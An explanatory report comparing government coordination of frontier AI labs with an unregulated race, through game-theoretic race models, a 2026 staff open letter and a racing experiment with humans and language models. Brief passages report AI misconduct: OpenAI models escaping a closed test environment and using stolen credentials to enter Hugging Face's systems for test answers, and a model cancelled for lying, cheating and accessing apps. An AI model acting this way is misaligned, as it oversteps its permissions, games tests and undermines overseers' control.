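# Government coordination of frontier AI labs compared with an unregulated race

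## What are the two paths, and how would we tell which is better?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and OpenAI, for one, is openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work.

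Until recently each lab decided for itself how fast to go. Many people, including a good number at the labs, now think the outcome would be better if governments coordinated the pace and safety of the work. Others expect politics to make the outcome worse. Both positions are bets, because the world can follow only one path and nobody will see how the other would have turned out.

### Why the question became pressing

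AI has started to do the work of AI researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* recounts that the figure was in the low single digits before early 2025. A model might eventually be able to design and train its own successor, which could then do the same a little faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the worry is that progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. Anthropic said that it had not reached that point and that it was not inevitable.

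Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a lab can write a great deal of code and learn little from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Growth in computing power does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence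 that METR found most informative. If the central figure is right, safety researchers at Anthropic now have about six months to prepare for a gain in capability that used to take a year.

Safety work was already behind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

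### Two ends of a scale

In an unregulated race, each lab sets its own speed and gains by arriving before its rivals. Under government coordination, public authorities set or enforce shared limits on speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this contrast mathematically. Each lab chooses a value $x$. When all labs choose the same $x$, it determines their arrival date $T(x)$ and the hazard $H(x)$ that the industry creates. In a race, each lab picks the $x$ that maximises its own payoff, taking the others' choices as given. The race settles at a Nash equilibrium $x_R$, where no lab would gain by changing its choice alone. Under coordination, all labs use the same $x$, which maximises the sum of their payoffs.

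That definition assumes that whoever sets the common $x$ sets it well, and much of the disagreement is about whether a real government would. It also adds up the labs' payoffs, which need not match everyone else's interests. An industry could coordinate perfectly in this sense and still go faster than the public would choose.

Between the two ends lie several degrees of involvement:

- No involvement: each lab chooses its own speed and safety standards, under the laws that apply to any company.
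- Permission to cooperate: the government assures labs that they may agree on safety limits without breaking antitrust law, which, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains, might otherwise condemn a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output.
- A voluntary accord: the government sponsors shared promises that no law enforces, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence belongs roughly here.
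- Mandatory testing: the law obliges a lab to let outsiders examine its models and to hold back any that fail.
- A common rule on speed: a limit binds every frontier lab at once, for example a duty to stop development when a model crosses a stated capability threshold.
- A centralised project: a single government-led effort replaces or absorbs the competing labs.

The United States in 2026 is between the two paths. Nolan reports that over the summer, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government was heavily involved, but it acted case by case, with few published rules, and its actions concerned the release of finished models more than the speed of the research behind them.

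The arguments depend on which level of coordination a person is defending. Outside testing can be cheap and useful even if a centralised project would be dangerous, so the case for each has to be made separately. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and evaluators placed inside the labs with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he called a pause infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). He calls his approach pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping.

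### Why a worried lab does not just slow down

If lab leaders are worried, they could in principle slow down today. The usual explanation for why they don't is a collective action problem, which a table with two labs can show. The numbers rank the four possible outcomes for each lab from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
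| Lab A speeds up | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A does better by speeding up, because it wins the market (4 against 3). If B speeds up, A still does better by speeding up, because otherwise it falls behind and the danger remains anyway (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both speed up and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unilateral restraint, meaning one lab slows down while its rivals remain free to continue, gives that lab the lowest payoff in the table. Anthropic has made this point about itself in a statement quoted by Felstead, which says a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

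A rule that applies to both labs removes the two outcomes in which they behave differently, so the only options left are that both slow down or both speed up.

All of this depends on the ranking, which is an assumption. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the ranking depends on the risk of disaster. In each round, two players who both develop safely earn 1 point each, and two who both develop unsafely earn 2 each. A player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4, and the rival earns 0.6. Without any risk of disaster, there is no dilemma, because both players are better off racing. The game then adds a chance that a player who develops unsafely loses everything. Over a whole race, including the prize for winning, a pair that always plays safe can expect 59 points each. A pair that always plays unsafe can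 expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The two are equal when the risk is 9/68, or about 13%. Above that level, both players would do better by playing safe, but the unsafe move still earns more points in any single round.

The 13% applies only to that game, not to the real industry, but the general lesson carries over. If racing adds little danger, labs that race are not in a trap, at least in terms of their own interests. If it adds so much that even the winner expects to end up worse off, a lab that understood this would slow down whatever its rivals did. The dilemma exists only between these extremes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the standard table on the grounds that the danger is high. It presents a similar matrix, notes that only the order of the numbers matters, and rejects the claim that racing is each actor's best strategy, arguing that racing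 raises several risks for the racer as well and makes the opponent more likely to race.

The table also leaves out the public. Even if both labs were better off racing, the public might be worse off, and a government could have good reason to step in even though the labs faced no dilemma.

### Four yardsticks

To say that one path is better, one has to say better at what. Four measures cover most of the dispute.

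Catastrophe probability is the chance, within a stated model or forecast, of losing control of AI or of a comparable disaster. Estimates vary widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, describes experts as split between a 2–20% and a 90%+ chance that AI destroys civilisation. For comparing the two paths, the estimate itself matters less than how much coordination would change it. Someone who puts the chance at 90% but thinks governments could do nothing about it has less reason to favour coordination than someone who puts it at 10% and thinks governments could halve it.

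Power concentration means a small group gaining control over others that normal checks cannot undo. Either path could lead to this, since a lab might win the race outright or a government might end up running the only project. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the present contest between a handful of "unencumbered tech companies" is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he is just as unwilling to let Amodei set the pace for everybody. Critics of coordination fear an international authority that nobody can remove.

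A slowdown would also delay or lose some of AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If cures are delayed, some people will die before they can benefit from them. A catastrophe would destroy these benefits too, so a slower path might deliver more of them in the end if it made disaster much less likely.

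The last yardstick is the US position against foreign rivals, which in American debate nearly always means China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that US labs and policymakers fear slowing down alone would give up the lead just as Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap.

A path can do better on one of these yardsticks and worse on another. A centralised project might end the race among American labs but concentrate power more than any other arrangement on the scale. A strict speed limit on AI development might reduce the probability of catastrophe but also delay new medicines and shrink the lead over China. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still prefer different paths, because they weigh the yardsticks differently. In practice, they tend to disagree about the forecasts too.

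### The bet, as the labs' own staff put it

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society may need "the option to buy time". According to the statement, no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

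*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports 1,134 signatures at the letter's launch, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories were a small minority of the workforce but included a notable share of its senior scientists. SpaceX was notably absent.

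The signatories did not commit to slowing down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the ability to have one later, with a third party's support. The letter leaves open what would trigger a slowdown, who would call it, how long it would last, what would happen to a lab that cheated, and which level of the scale it supports. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Soares complained of soft-pedalling and would have asked for an option to stop. In thezvi's view, the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people with quite different views of the danger sign. Because of that vagueness, the signatures show wide support among senior researchers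 for creating a way to slow down, but much less about who should control it or how far it should go.

Some signatories have since gone further. By September, Amodei was arguing that the slowdown should begin, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. By December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) was describing the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

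Supporters of coordination think a good outcome is more likely with a government-backed limit on all labs at once, ready before it is needed, than if each lab chooses its own speed. Opponents think governments would handle this worse than competition does. They expect officials to understand the technology late, listen too much to the companies they are meant to restrain, and keep their new powers long after the need has passed. They also expect that China would catch up and sick people would wait longer for treatment. They think it is safer to let several labs compete and correct their failures as they appear than to give anyone control over all of them.

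## Why would competing labs go faster than they want to?

A table with two labs and two moves can show that labs might speed up against their own wishes, but not how much faster they would go or what makes the problem worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), first released as a technical report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the model of an AI race that much of the later work starts from.

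### Trading safety for speed

In this model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

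A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e=0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e=1$ regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. On the other hand, the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

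$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

When $\mu=1$ and enmity is $e=1$, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 0% with two teams and 60% with five.

The teams don't want this outcome. With two teams at full enmity, each has a one-in-two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-two chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. Competition halves the payoff even though both teams fully understand the danger and neither is reckless by temperament.

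When $\mu$ is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When $\mu$ is close to zero, skimping on safety is nearly the only way to get ahead, and no team takes any precautions. Nobody knows which case is closer to the real industry.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, $\mu=2$ and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, because a team that finds out it is weak has a reason to take more risk. It is 42% when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

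That result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also lets luck affect who wins. In its model, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when a small lead almost settles the race. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the fiercer competition between those who discover that they are close. So the original finding is a weak argument for keeping AI labs from knowing each other's capabilities.

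### Adding a clock

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include time, as each team picks a safety level once and the race is over. The current debate is largely about how many months a slower race would take and what people could do with them. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes time in his model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

The model covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates the coding in AI research and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab divides its stock of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. A lab chooses $x$, the share that goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5% and customers get the rest.

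More research compute speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Progress also accelerates over time because each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does, and because AI helps with the research, which makes the same compute yield ten times as much progress at the end of the period as at the beginning. A lab that devotes half of its compute to capability research covers the full distance in 18 months, about 15 for the first half and three for the second. If it halves that share to 25%, it finishes only about four months later, because it reaches the later stages with more compute.

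At each moment there is some hazard $\lambda$, a monthly rate at which a catastrophe might happen:

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the level of capability and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The term $h(F)$ is the danger from using a model that capable, and it accrues every month. The term $k(F)\dot F$ is the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the pace of progress. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both dangers. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

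Adding up $\lambda$ over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the catastrophe probability is $1-e^{-H}$. Gan sets this probability at 75% for labs running at full speed, so $H$ is about 1.39.

A slower lab knows more by the time it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there. At full speed, one more month of delay removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.026 through extra exposure. Using unrounded figures, the net reduction is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month, which Gan calls the value of a month, $V$. It falls as labs slow down, because less hazard is left for another month to remove.

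### How much danger a lab accepts to save a month

The labs in this model care only about their own expected profits. Lab $n$ tries to maximise

$$U_n=e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\;e^{-rT(x_n)}\;(\Pi p_n+B)$$

The first factor is the chance that none of the $N$ labs causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out all of them. The second discounts later arrival at a rate of $r$ per month. In the last factor, $B$ is the lab's future value regardless of who leads the market, $\Pi$ is a prize for commercial leadership, and $p_n$ is the lab's chance of winning that prize.

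Gan calls the competition for the prize the contest. A parameter $\kappa$ sets how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by $e^{\kappa}$. With $\kappa=0.075$, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

Suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed and one of them considers arriving a month sooner. It gains $r$ from having its money earlier. The month's lead also raises its probability of winning from $1/N$ by $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. As a fraction of everything the lab has at stake, this increase is worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi=\Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

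Against this, the lab makes its own survival less likely. Its research accounts for one $N$th of the industry's hazard, so the month costs it $V/N$. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

$$\frac{V}{N}=r+\frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives

$$V=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the minimum hazard that another month of delay must remove for a racing lab to accept it. For three labs, with $r=0.25\%$, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, the hurdle is $3\times0.25\%+0.075\times2\times0.5=0.75\%+7.5\%$, or about 8.3% a month.

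Under a common rule, all the labs use the same research share and arrive together, so no lab improves its odds and the contest term disappears. The danger also rises for all of them, and each lab counts the full rise. Only discounting remains, so the hurdle for accepting a delay is $r$, or 0.25% a month. Labs in a race therefore reject delays that remove up to 33 times as much danger as they would require to accept them jointly.

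Part of the difference comes from the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed creates for others. A lab that speeds up puts its two rivals' businesses at risk as well as its own, but it weighs only the loss to itself. This raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%. Competition between the labs accounts for the other 7.5 percentage points.

### What the model gives

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
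|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an input. Gan assumed the 18 months, the 75% and the 50% research share, then chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would pick that share. The model's findings are in the other rows, which show how the same labs would behave if their situation changed.

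The common rule in the last row is the one that is best for the labs themselves, giving no weight to anyone else's safety. In the race, a lab has a 25% chance of surviving to benefit, and after discounting it expects about 24% of the value it would get from certain survival and instant arrival. Under the common rule, it expects about 79%. Three purely selfish companies would each more than triple their expected value by agreeing to take almost six years instead of a year and a half, so in the race they are going faster than they want to.

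Better safety work leaves the pressure to race in place, and labs respond to the lower risk by speeding up. If safety research were 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 63%. But because the danger is lower, racing labs would raise the share of compute they devote to capability research to 61%, and the probability would drop only to 66%. Forcing every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, five times the baseline, would have a similar effect. The labs would use all their remaining compute for capability research, leaving none for customers, and the probability would drop only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4%.

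### Is it the prize or the shared danger?

The contest makes up most of the racing hurdle, and in the baseline, removing it solves most of the problem. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. This 63-point drop is 91% of the 69-point drop that a common rule would produce.

But the order can also be reversed. If each lab first had to count all the harm its speed does to the others, perhaps because of a perfect liability law, while the contest continued, the hurdle would be $r+\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, or 2.75% a month, and the catastrophe probability would be 33%. Ending the contest would then lower that probability to 6%, which accounts for only 39% of the total gap. Averaged over both orders, its share is about 65%.

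The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every benefit of speed, including better odds, were three times as large. Neither force alone can sustain anything close to a 50% research share. These figures can therefore support blaming the race on either commercial rivalry or unpriced risk.

The split also changes with the level of danger. Gan reran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers this to 3.8%, so the gap is 21 points instead of 69, and a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest now explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. The labs also gain less from coordinating. By the model's formulas, a common rule would raise their expected value by about a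 fifth, whereas in the baseline it more than triples that value.

If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50% research share, even without a prize for being first. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though these figures are probably too low here because they aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff. Even at 5%, one more month at a 50% research share removes slightly more hazard (0.31%) than the labs would jointly require (0.25%). They would still prefer to go a little slower, but would have little reason to push for it.

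### How much weight the numbers can bear

The drop from 75% to 6% requires labs to cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 0.06%, which is close to a halt. The takeoff still finishes in 69 months only because compute keeps doubling every six months. By the end, a lab has nearly 3,000 times as much compute as it started with, so 0.06% of it is more than the lab's entire initial stock. The model assumes this growth. It doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't be used to judge whether investors would keep paying for data centres at that rate while the labs improved their models so slowly.

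A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months gets about 40% of the benefit of the full rule. At best, it lowers the risk to 47%, compared with 53% in a race between two labs. The 47% figure is probably more relevant to a rule confined to the United States. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted.

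The 47% might be too pessimistic, though. The baseline assumes that people learn the same amount from a month of safety research at every stage. AI Futures Project thinks that time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when AI systems are capable enough to help with the research, and criticises fixed compute shares for adding most of the extra time too early. If that is right, a rule that added its 12 months in the later stages could do better.

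Most of the inputs behind these results come from one worked example in the same proposal. AI Futures Project assumed three companies, an 18-month takeoff, and a risk of 75% at full speed or about 40% under a system of safety cases. Safety cases are structured arguments, checked by outsiders, that an AI system's risk is below a set limit. AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan treated the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to calculate how much a month of safety research achieves. The proposal did not tie the 40% to such a pause.

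The model's result depends more on that last step than on any other. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and labs wouldn't slow down either in a race or under a common rule. So the case for going slower depends on whether people would learn enough in the extra time, and on whether they would keep learning at the same rate for more than five years. Someone who thinks that alignment research is stuck, or that it only advances when there are stronger models to study, should expect the 69 months to bring much less benefit than the model predicts.

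Some other assumptions matter less. A discount rate of 3% a year is low for a technology company, but raising it to 9% would move the common rule only to 55 months and 12%, the same as the "no prize" row. Gan also tried full-speed takeoffs of 9 to 36 months. With $\kappa$ held fixed, the risk across that range is 66 to 79% in the race and 4 to 10% under a common rule. All of those runs still assume that full speed means a 75% risk, so they don't show how the results would change if full speed were more or less dangerous.

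The value of a head start, $\kappa$, matters more, and nobody has measured it. If $\kappa$ is half as large, three racing labs devote only 8% of their compute to capability research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as large, they go as fast as they can. In the AI industry, $\kappa$ could be small because customers can switch to a better model when one comes out, which would make any lead temporary. But it could also be large, because a lab whose AI does its research might turn a small lead into a permanent one.

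The model leaves out foreign rivals and the public. Without foreign rivals, a common rule looks better than it would be in practice, since a competitor not bound by the rule could keep going. The 69 months could be too short or too long, because the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe but would also wait longer for AI's benefits.

### Would fewer labs help?

In the table, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth lab makes no difference only because research has already reached its ceiling of 95%. Gan keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given research share, so the increase comes entirely from the labs' incentives. With more rivals, each lab can win more leadership from others and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three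 and 10.6% with four.

One could object that the model leaves out the danger each new lab itself adds. When Gan gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, the incentives become less clear, and individual labs may even slow down as others join. The total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. Gan gives every lab its own compute and holds its safety effort fixed, whereas in their model each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and both the pace and the risk go up. Armstrong and colleagues' model mostly gives the same result. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then gamble, and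 a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

The agreement between the three models is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a particular model's design. But all three assume a large reward for being first, so they aren't independent confirmations. They also leave out the danger of leaving so much power with one or two organisations, so they don't settle whether governments should want fewer labs.

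Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a result that the simple table misses. Above a certain number of firms, firms keep racing toward AGI even when the danger is so high that the winner should expect a loss. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy in Chicago, explained why in an account published by the school (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

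Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner can expect $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$, and a firm that loses the race can expect $-8$. If nobody built AGI, they would all get 0. Winning is therefore worse for a firm than nobody building AGI, but quitting while the others continue is worse still, so every firm stays in the race.

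The number of firms also determines whether giving them more resources lowers the risk. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are only a few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk, but above the critical number of firms the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire with two or three labs and work as intended with many. The models differ on what happens when a single lab holds back. Harris School of Public Policy reports that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, whereas in Gan's baseline they only partly match the slowdown.

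Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied, "I would prefer that." Their answers fit the models of a race but are weak evidence for them, because a chief executive gives up nothing by promising restraint on a condition that he does not expect anyone to meet. Amodei went on to say how hard an enforceable agreement would be.

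The models also can't represent the bargain the two men described. As Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh note in a companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms in the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita decide once and for all. Gan's labs likewise pick one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff. None of these firms or labs can slow down for a month, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

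## Are real labs cutting safety because of competition?

In the formal models, competition makes labs go faster and take less care. Real labs are clearly going faster, but that doesn't prove they are taking less care. A lab can speed up because its tools have improved, with its safety checks unchanged, and a lab that is in no hurry can still have a bad accident. Blaming competition would also require knowing how the lab would behave without rivals, and nobody has seen a frontier lab in that position. Some researchers have therefore put people into an artificial race, where the researchers can set the incentives.

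### What people do in an artificial race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished it. Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing against the other. Unlike the firms in the formal models, they could watch their rival and change their strategy.

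In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step. Unsafe development moves it forward 1.5 steps and earns more points that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

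Only winners risk losing points for choosing unsafe development. A winner's chance of losing all their points, including the prize, is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. Different groups played with maximums of 10%, 60% and 90%.

Even at 90%, players have a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins with 110.4 points and has only a 10% chance of losing them, for an expected score of about 99. But if both players reason this way, each needs to make one more unsafe move than the other, which raises the risk.

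After the first round, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices may have little to do with the lower risk. South Africans made up 69% of that group but only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other.

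The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would also play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind seemed more likely to turn unsafe, but this result is borderline and depends on whether the analysis includes the player's first move. When a player had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to stay unsafe. Domingos and Han hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance, so the results are best treated as hypotheses to test.

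The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every player had a rival. Some people might have chosen the unsafe option just because it earned more points. The danger in the game falls only on the player who creates it, whereas a catastrophe caused by a lab would hit everyone. A real lab might therefore be more reckless, if it ignores the harm to others, or more careful, if the people who run it don't want to hurt anyone. The game can show that people will match a rival's risks with £2 at stake, but not how often a company's board would.

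### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played by the same rules. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time.

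A model may have played without understanding the game, so these results may not be a reliable ranking of how cautious the models are. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small model that was not among these seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the effect of the cover story on the model's choices depended on which letter meant safe.

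At each level of risk, some human players were almost always safe and others almost always unsafe, although they all faced the same incentives. If the same is true of the people who run AI companies, race incentives influence labs but don't determine what each one does. The formal models would suggest that unsafe play rises steadily with the number of players, but it did not in races among three to five language models. These were exploratory tests of a few language models, so they are weak evidence about companies.

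### Faster work at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence of speed at a real lab is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and, as Lorica reports, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the work from accelerating further over the next year. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier research could be smaller.

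METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. A lab with no rivals would also get faster with the same tools, so competition isn't needed to explain the speed-up. Competition may affect how much of the gain goes into building stronger models and how much into checking them, but an estimate of speed doesn't measure that.

OpenAI has also been releasing models quickly. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. We would expect companies competing for customers to release models this quickly, but the dates don't show how carefully OpenAI tested each one.

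The outside evidence on Anthropic's care is mixed. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company in a race has a motive to decide that it is still below such a threshold, but it could also make that judgment honestly, because the evidence is hard to interpret.

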